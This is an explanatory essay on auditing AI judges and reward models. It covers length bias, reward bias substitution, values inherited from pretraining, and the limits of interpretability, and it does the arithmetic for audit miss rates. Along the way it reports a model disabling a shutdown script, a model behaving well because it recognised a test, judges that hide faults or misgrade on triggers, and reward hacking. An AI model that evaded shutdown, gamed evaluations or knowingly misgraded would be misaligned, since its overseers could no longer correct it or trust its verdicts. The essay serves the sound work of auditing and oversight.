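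Even a weak correlation between score and length matters when the highest-scoring answer is chosen from many. If scores and lengths follow a bell curve, the highest of 64 scores is about 2.3 standard deviations above average. A correlation of −0.228 would then make the chosen answer about half a standard deviation shorter than average.

The correction mostly had little effect on quality. Lamparth and colleagues compared the answers selected by the corrected reward models with those selected by the originals, using a measure that adjusts for length. The corrected models won between 48.2% and 51.2% of the comparisons. The clearest loss was on maths, where accuracy with the RewardBench 2 model fell from 71.5% to 67.9%. The researchers used one standard setting of the correction for every model, so tuning might improve the results.

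A white-box correction did better. It finds the direction in the reward model's final activations that separates long from short answers to the same prompt, then removes it. This brought the correlation closer to zero on AlpacaEval for all five models and improved the selected answers for four of them. The result supports the idea that a short route from activations to score is useful. But the correction also benefited from comparing answers within each prompt, so access to internals may not fully explain its success.

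### Auditing a scorer under pressure

Training a model against a reward model applies more pressure than best-of-n selection, because the trained model can learn to write answers it would rarely have written before. Lamparth and colleagues trained a small Llama model against a version of Skywork-V2 with a length penalty. At the strongest penalty, average length fell from 204 tokens to 170, and accuracy on multiple-choice questions hardly changed. But accuracy on open trivia questions fell from 56% to 41% and the model's stated confidence rose from 0.80 to 0.84, neither of which had happened in training without the penalty.

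They call this reward bias substitution, meaning that correcting one bias shifts the pressure onto another. Here, they think the length penalty discouraged the model from expressing doubt, which takes extra words and which reward models already tend to score lower. They did not directly test whether the reward model's preference for confidence caused the change, and they used only one reward model and one model in training.

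They also prove that no score computed on fixed audit data can always tell a successful correction from a harmful one. In a simplified case, the reward is the sum of an answer's length, confidence and quality, and the correction removes length. Training raises each property in proportion to how strongly it goes along with the reward in the answers the model wrote before training. Removing length from the reward therefore changes the average quality after training by:

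change in quality = −Cov(length, quality) / β

The parameter β controls how closely training keeps the model to its original behaviour. The correction raises quality by 0.5/β if the covariance between length and quality in the model's original answers is −0.5, and lowers it by the same amount if the covariance is +0.5. Both cases have the same reward model, correction and audit data, so they also have the same audit scores.

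Looking inside the reward model would not help either, because its weights are also the same. Only the model that developers train with it differs. A reward model therefore needs to be audited under the optimization pressure it will face, by using it to select answers or briefly train a model, then examining the results. Lamparth and colleagues recommend doing this with at least two different starting models and measuring length, confidence and flattery as well as correctness. They reviewed 30 published works on correcting such biases, and none reported enough to show that a correction had succeeded without causing another bias.

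An audit under pressure can also show that a bias matters less than it seemed. Wang, Arcuschin and Conmy point out that a model may never learn some of the biases they found, because its answers are so unlike the ones that trigger them. For example, a model that never writes triple spaces can't earn a reward for them, though an attacker who wanted a high score could still add them on purpose.

### A narrow output with a broad interior

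The main objection to the claim that narrow scorers are easier to audit is that a reward model is usually built from a general language model. Developers replace the part that predicts words with one that outputs a score, then fine-tune the rest. Most of the original model's knowledge and concepts may remain, and the reward model can draw on any of them to compute the score.

*Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (Christian, Thompson and colleagues, 2026) presents strong evidence for the claim in its title. It compared how reward models based on Llama and Gemma ranked words that psychologists associate with agency (such as success and ability) or communion (such as friendship and family). Across 54 prompts, the Llama-based models ranked agency words higher than the Gemma-based models did, and the Gemma-based models ranked communion words higher. The pattern reversed for prompts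 about the worst thing ever.

They traced the difference to the language models the developers had started from. For each possible answer, let p be the probability that Gemma gives it and q the probability that Llama gives it. The researchers scored each answer by:

½(p + q) · (log q − log p)

The first factor keeps very rare answers from dominating, and the second measures how much more likely Llama is to give the answer. An answer with a probability of 0.40 in Llama and 0.05 in the other model scores about 0.47. A meaningless token that is a thousand times more likely in Llama, but whose probability in Llama is one in a billion, scores almost zero. "Freedom" had the highest score of more than 85,000 shared tokens, and "Love" had the second lowest, just above a formatting symbol.

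Christian and colleagues then trained their own reward models from Llama and Gemma with identical preference data and settings. In one pair of models, the gap narrowed for about the first third of training, then stopped closing. Reducing the difference substantially took roughly 100,000 preference pairs, and reward models based on Qwen still differed from both after that many. Another group's reward models, which kept the part that predicts words, showed a clear gap after more than 630,000 pairs. An auditor who checked only the preference data, or looked only for what fine-tuning had changed, would miss such values.

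Judges that reason in writing are a further problem for the argument. A judge that writes 500 tokens before its verdict runs the whole network for each token, and every token can affect the next. Its last step may be as simple as a reward model's, but the explanation may already have determined the verdict by then, as it had in Xu's experiments.

Grading difficult work also requires broad understanding. A judge of mathematical proofs has to follow the proofs, and a judge of code has to recognise security flaws that the author may have hidden. Developers could make a judge easier to inspect by using a smaller model, but it would probably miss more errors. The judges that oversee the most capable models are therefore likely to have the most complicated internals.

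A narrow output prevents an auditor from using some of the best tools. In AuditBench, the three most successful tools worked by getting a model to write something other than an ordinary reply. An auditor can't use them to uncover a hidden objective in a reward model that only returns a number, and can't ask the model to explain a score.

The tractability argument therefore applies to some judges much more than to others:

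| Kind of judge | Steps before the verdict | How much of the argument applies |
|---|---|---|
| Reward model that returns one number | One pass through the network | All the points about output and the short route to the score |
| Chat model that prints only a letter | One pass | Nearly the same points, with the gap between the scores for "A" and "B" as the number |
| Judge that explains before its verdict | One pass for every token | Mainly the last step, which may only repeat the explanation |
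| Judge that uses tools | Many passes, with new information from outside | Very little |

For the first two kinds, an auditor can easily and precisely measure the effect of a named feature, such as length or a company's name, but a narrow output makes it only slightly easier to find every feature that could affect the score. A small reward model trained for one simple check might also be narrower internally, but small size alone doesn't guarantee this. The reward models that Christian and colleagues trained had only 2 to 3 billion parameters, and they still inherited values from the models they started as.

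## How much an audit must show before a judge is trusted

An auditor could give a developer two different reasons to trust a judge. One is that the auditor listed everything the judge represents and found nothing dangerous, which is the aim of enumerative safety. The other is that the auditor ran targeted checks, which test for particular faults using methods that have caught them before.

### Listing everything a judge represents

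Enumerative safety grew out of a problem that Chris Olah and other Anthropic researchers met when they tried to understand a network by working out what each neuron responds to. Most neurons in a language model respond to many unrelated things. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume, Olah and colleagues (2022) studied a likely reason, which they call superposition. A network can store more features than it has neurons by giving them overlapping directions.

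"Toy Models of Superposition" describes a small network that had to store five features in two dimensions. When the features were active on most inputs, the network kept the two most important and dropped the rest. When they were rarely active, it kept all five, with some interference between them. Five directions spread evenly around a circle are 72° apart, so a feature with an activation of 1 also registers as about 0.31 (the cosine of 72°) along each neighbouring direction. If a judge stored "flatters the grader" and "mentions a company" in neighbouring directions like these, an auditor reading the flattery direction would get a weak signal from every answer that mentioned a company.

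Elhage and colleagues argue that a method for undoing superposition would let researchers list all of a model's features. Researchers could then start to make claims about the whole model, such as that it has no circuit for deliberate deception. Such claims would cover faults that nobody had thought to look for. The list would also include any feature that responds to a trigger, even if the trigger never came up during the audit.

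A complete list of a model's concepts is a long way off. In *The Urgency of Interpretability* (2025), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, reports that the company found over 30 million features in Claude 3 Sonnet, a medium-sized model, but he thinks even a small model may contain a billion or more concepts. On those figures, the company had found at most about 3% of the concepts in Claude 3 Sonnet.

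The labels would have to be right too. If an auditor labelled a billion features and got one in a thousand wrong, a million labels would be wrong, and the label for the feature that mattered could be among them.

Even a complete and correctly labelled list of features would not show how the judge combines them. A feature for a company's name and a feature for an answer's quality are both harmless, but if a later layer adds the first to the second, the judge will favour that company. A billion features form about 5 × 10¹⁷ pairs, so nobody could check the combinations one by one. The auditor would need some general account of how the judge turns features into verdicts.

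### Checking for named faults

Targeted checks require much less. The auditor lists the faults that would matter, such as preferring longer answers, favouring one company or becoming lenient when the stakes are high. For each fault, the auditor needs a test that has caught it in judges known to have it. If the tests work, the auditor doesn't need a complete list of features.

The weakness of this approach is that the judge's actual fault may not be on the auditor's list. Let c be the share of the total risk that comes from faults on the list, and let m be the miss rate of the tests for those faults. Then:

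overall miss rate = 1 − c · (1 − m)

If the list of faults covers 60% of the risk and the tests miss 5% of the faults they target, the overall miss rate is 43%. Perfect tests would only lower it to 40%. An auditor in this position should work on finding new faults to test for, but nobody can measure how much of the risk the list covers.

A longer list of tests also produces more false alarms. If each of ten independent tests flags 5% of sound judges, about 40% of sound judges will fail at least one. This is manageable if a follow-up test can show whether each failure is a false alarm, as it usually can for problems such as length bias.

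Both standards therefore depend on a list that nobody can prove complete. The list of faults has a practical advantage, because when an open-ended search finds a new fault, such as the reward model's bias toward triple spaces, auditors can add a test for it to every later audit.

### Amodei's brain scan and Nanda's doubts

Amodei hopes that interpretability will eventually provide a "brain scan" for AI models, a checkup with a high probability of finding many kinds of problem, including tendencies to deceive or seek power. He would bet strongly on reaching this within 5 to 10 years, and says Anthropic aims to "reliably detect most model problems" by 2027. Whether that would be enough for a judge depends on what share of problems "most" means, which could be as low as 51%, though Amodei presumably has a higher figure in mind.

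He also compares interpretability to a test set, the data researchers hold back from training so they can measure performance honestly. Developers should be very hesitant to train a model on interpretability results, and should avoid checking them too often during one production run, because each check leaks a little information into training.

Repeated audits can mislead people. Suppose a faulty judge has a 20% chance of passing each audit, and the developer responds to each failure with a change that doesn't fix the fault. If the audits are independent, the judge has an 89% chance of passing at least one of ten. A developer who reports a clean audit should therefore also report how many audits came before it.

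Neel Nanda, who leads Google DeepMind's mechanistic interpretability team, used to see interpretability as a realistic path to highly reliable safeguards, on the grounds that a deceptive model can easily fake its outputs but its internal processing would be much harder to fake. In *Interpretability Will Not Reliably Find Deceptive AI* (2025), Nanda rejects this argument because it holds black-box methods to a stricter standard than interpretability.

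Nanda gives several reasons for doubting that interpretability will become reliable enough. The tools make errors and miss things, and researchers have no ground truth to check their explanations against. Models also seem to contain a long tail of messy rules of thumb alongside their cleaner structure. Above all, an auditor who finds no deception may simply have overlooked it. He is more optimistic about using interpretability to show that a model is misaligned.

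He tentatively suggests that "high reliability" might mean a 99.9% chance of stopping a catastrophe. In the post's comments, he adds that he would be shocked if probes could give more than 99% confidence on new generations of models under unfamiliar conditions.

Nanda and Amodei disagree mainly about how reliable interpretability tools can become. Amodei wants to use interpretability alongside other techniques, and Nanda edited his post after noticing that Amodei had not claimed it was the only reliable path. The results on planted faults so far fit Nanda's view better, since no white-box method has come close to a 1% miss rate on a varied set of faults. But Amodei is predicting what future tools will do, so these results can't refute his forecast.

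Nanda's post drew several replies that matter for judges:

- One commenter pointed out that if a safe model and a dangerous one behave identically in every black-box test, those tests can't tell them apart. Some faults may therefore require a look inside, however unreliable the tools are.
- Another worried that black-box methods look strong because researchers have tested them on model organisms, whose outputs have had much less training than a commercial chatbot's. If so, the black-box tools that did best in AuditBench might do worse on a commercial judge.
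- A third argued that enumerative safety is unnecessary, because developers only need to know whether a model's level of deception is high and rising or low and falling. This could work for comparing successive versions of a judge with the same probe, but a judge that misgrades only after a rare trigger would look fine in every version.

The most ambitious reply was that if researchers understood 99.9% of a model, they could run only that part and leave out the rest. For a judge, this would mean grading with a reconstruction built from understood features instead of the original activations. Nanda objected that the exact values of those features might carry information missing from their labels. Another commenter doubted that any existing explanation accounts for more than 20–50% of even the tiny part of a model it describes.

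### Google DeepMind's turn to measurable tasks

Nanda's team changed its research programme to match these doubts. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (December 2025), the team said it had stopped trying to fully reverse-engineer neural networks. It now starts from a safety problem and measures progress on a proxy task, which stands in for the real goal and can be tested on today's models.

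The team's experience with sparse autoencoders (SAEs) helps explain the change. The team spent much of 2024 trying to lower their reconstruction error without knowing how low it had to be or what lowering it would let anyone do. An auditor who reports that an SAE explains 90% of the variance in a judge's activations has the same problem. The number of planted faults the auditor caught would be much easier to interpret.

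The team also recommends trying the simplest methods first. In one experiment, a Gemini model solved maths problems in an environment set to shut it down before it finished, and it sometimes disabled the shutdown script. This looked like self-preservation, but the model's written reasoning suggested that it was confused about which instruction took priority. When the researchers stated in the prompt that shutdown took priority, the model always complied.

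An auditor could test a suspect judge in the same way. For example, a judge might pass a wrong answer when the prompt mentions another model's shutdown. The auditor can first read the judge's explanation, then add a line to the prompt saying that correctness outweighs every other consideration. If the misgrading stops, the judge may have misunderstood its instructions. If it continues, there is more reason to examine the judge's activations.

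Proxy tasks can mislead too, as the team acknowledges. A lie detector that only catches explicit admissions, such as "I should lie now", would do well on a benchmark of such admissions but miss strategic deception. The team similarly criticizes Anthropic's hidden-objective game, where some winning solutions amounted to a sophisticated text search.

Leo Gao, lead author of OpenAI's study of SAEs on GPT-4, defended the older goal a few days later. *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* (Gao, 2025) argues that when several hypotheses are hard to tell apart, understanding a model's mechanisms makes it much easier to work out what is going on. The shirt question is a good example, because a weak judge, a biased judge and a judge that knowingly misgrades can all print B.

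One difficulty for Gao's argument is that another part of the judge could override the mechanism an auditor has found. To be certain why the judge printed B, the auditor would have to rule out relevant hidden structure anywhere in the network, which again requires near-complete understanding. Partial understanding can still make one explanation much more likely than the others. In practice, this brings Gao's argument closer to the pragmatic programme than the two titles suggest.

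Other critics think the pragmatic programme favours the wrong research. In the comments on *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, one researcher argued that planning for near-term payoffs steers people away from major discoveries, since Newton and Darwin could not have predicted how theirs would be used. Another replied that the vast majority of progress comes from incremental work. *The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap* objects that when interpretability has to beat black-box baselines, work survives if it raises a score, whether or not it produces understanding.

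These objections matter more for the future of the field than for a developer who has to approve a judge this month. The developer needs to know how often the available tools catch faults, which the pragmatic programme is designed to measure. But without the long-term research, auditors may never get a method that detects faults they haven't listed.

### From detection rates to remaining risk

The formula for clean audits shows how far current detection rates would take a developer. Suppose 5% of judges have a serious hidden fault and the audit raises no false alarms. In AuditBench, average success across all the tools was 51.3% on the easiest type of model and 22.2% on the hardest. If those were the rates at which an audit detects faulty judges, a clean result would leave these risks:

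| Detection rate | Miss rate | Risk before the audit | Risk after a clean result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 51.3% | 48.7% | 5% | 2.5% |
| 22.2% | 77.8% | 5% | 3.9% |

The calculation is only illustrative. AuditBench's agent had to name a fault it knew was there, while a real auditor has to decide whether there is one. That could be easier, because the auditor doesn't have to name the fault, or harder, because a sound judge will also produce odd-looking evidence. AuditBench's models were chat assistants rather than judges, and the calculation assumes no false alarms, which is untested.

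Average detection rates also don't show which faults are likely to remain. In AuditBench, the agent using chat alone missed concern for animal welfare in 4 of 64 runs and deference to mistaken users in 47 of 64. If a judge were equally likely to have a fault as easy to find as the first or one as hard to find as the second, about 92% of the risk left after a clean audit would come from the harder one. So when a developer trusts a judge because its audit was clean, any fault it still has is likely to be of a kind that audits often miss.

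The formula can also be turned around to find the miss rate an audit would need. If p is the risk before the audit and t is the highest risk the developer will accept after a clean result, then with no false alarms:

m = t · (1 − p) / (p · (1 − t))

For p = 5% and t = 0.1%, the audit can miss at most about 1.9% of faulty judges. To demonstrate this, researchers would have to plant many faults and see how many the audit catches. If it misses a share m of faults, it catches n in a row with probability (1 − m)ⁿ. Researchers can claim with 95% confidence that the miss rate is below m once that probability falls to 5%, which here takes about 156 planted faults, all caught. If the audit missed one, they would need about 250.

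These requirements depend heavily on the starting risk:

| Risk before the audit | Highest miss rate that leaves 0.1% | Planted faults needed, all caught |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 9.9% | 29 |
| 5% | 1.9% | about 156 |
| 20% | 0.4% | about 747 |

AuditBench has 14 behaviours. If a tool caught all 14, researchers could say with 95% confidence only that its miss rate was below about 19%. If that tool then found nothing in a judge, a 5% risk of a hidden problem would fall to at most about 1%.

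The 156 faults would also have to be representative of the faults that judges acquire in practice. Many copies of one easy fault would reach that number but prove very little. Getting a representative set is probably harder than getting a large enough one, because nobody has a catalogue of naturally occurring hidden faults in judges to sample from. Researchers could at least vary how they plant each fault and how well the judge hides it, since AuditBench's results changed so much with both.

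Each method can be less accurate if it is combined with others. In a July 2025 interview with the careers advice organisation 80,000 Hours, Nanda described himself as a convert to probes and called for a portfolio of different methods. Two independent audits that each miss 14% of faulty judges would together miss about 1.9%. If each audit missed 48.7%, it would take six to do at least as well. A portfolio should mix methods that fail for different reasons, such as a probe, a test under training pressure and a person reading transcripts, so that the audits are close to independent.

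### What Anthropic has found before releasing models

White-box methods have contributed to at least two of Anthropic's audits of new models. When the company evaluated Claude Sonnet 4.5, the rate of misaligned behaviour on its existing tests dropped to 0%. According to *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, this was because the model had become better at recognising tests and chose the most ethical action to pass.

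Anthropic's researchers identified a direction in the model's activations that tracked its awareness of being tested. When they subtracted it while the model ran, the rate of misaligned behaviour rose to roughly 8%. The direction came from a single pair of contrasting prompts. Sparse autoencoders did no better, despite years of research on them.

A change like this needs a control, because the subtracted direction might have contained something related to misalignment. In that case, the edit would have caused the bad behaviour instead of revealing it. Nanda's team doesn't think this happened with Sonnet 4.5 but calls it an important possibility to check.

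An auditor could adapt the experiment for a judge by subtracting the test-awareness direction while the judge graded answers of known quality, then counting how many verdicts changed. For comparison, the auditor would also subtract random directions of the same size and a direction for general strictness. If only the test-awareness edit made the judge favour its developer's models, that would be good evidence that its behaviour on ordinary tests was misleading.

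In the second audit, Anthropic used natural language autoencoders to examine Claude Opus 4.6. In both audits, interpretability was most useful for explaining something the auditors had already noticed, such as an improbable score of 0% or an answer in Russian. The auditors did not use it in either case to certify that a model had no hidden objective.

These findings also concerned how the models behave as assistants, not how they grade other models' answers. But Claude models serve as judges in safety research too, and a model could behave well as an assistant and still grade unfairly. A developer who plans to use a model as a judge should therefore test its grading separately.

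### How much evidence each use requires

Other industries that build dangerous systems must also decide how much evidence is enough. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) discusses the safety case, an organised argument that a system is safe enough to use in a particular context. Context matters for judges because the same judge might be good enough to help a person search transcripts but not to decide whether a model is released.

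The requirements below are a proposal based on the experiments described so far, and no regulator or standards body has adopted them. Each row adds to the requirements above it.

| Use of the judge | What a hidden fault could do | Evidence to require |
|---|---|---|
| Spot checks that a person reviews | Waste the person's time or hide some bad answers | Agreement with human labels on the same task, and tests for position and length bias |
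| Public leaderboards | Reward developers who imitate the judge's preferences | Controlled tests for favouring particular companies or model families, a comparison with judges from other developers, and a trigger scan if outsiders supplied training data |
| Reward for training | Pass a bias on to a new model | A trial under the pressure of selection or training with at least two starting models, a comparison with the judge's own starting model, and an audit of that starting model |
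| Release decisions | Let a dangerous model through | Targeted white-box checks with miss rates measured on planted faults in judges, a test of whether verdicts change when the judge is less aware of being tested, and people who read a random sample of what the judge passed |

The requirements become stricter as mistakes get harder to notice and undo. A person who reviews a spot check can correct a bad verdict immediately. A biased leaderboard can influence developers for months, but outsiders can rerun the comparison with another judge. A bias in a training reward ends up in the new model's weights, and removing it may require further training. After a model is released, some of the harm may be impossible to reverse.

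White-box evidence is essential only for the use in the last row of the table. For spot checks and leaderboards, the most likely faults are surface biases, which black-box tests find with little effort. For training, the trial under pressure is probably worth more than any inspection of the reward model's activations, since Lamparth and colleagues showed that the effect of a correction also depends on the model being trained. Internal inspection is still useful for explaining a bias the trial has revealed.

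Nobody seems to have published an audit of a judge that meets the requirements for release decisions. The main thing missing is the measured miss rate, which would require testing the audit on many judges with varied planted faults. Until such an audit exists, a developer can make a release decision depend less on the judge by having people read a random sample of the transcripts it approves. If 3% of the approvals are wrong, a person who reads 100 approved transcripts has about a 95% chance of seeing at least one mistake. If 0.1% are wrong, the chance is only about 10%, so the developer would also need a second judge from a different model family to choose which approved transcripts people should read.
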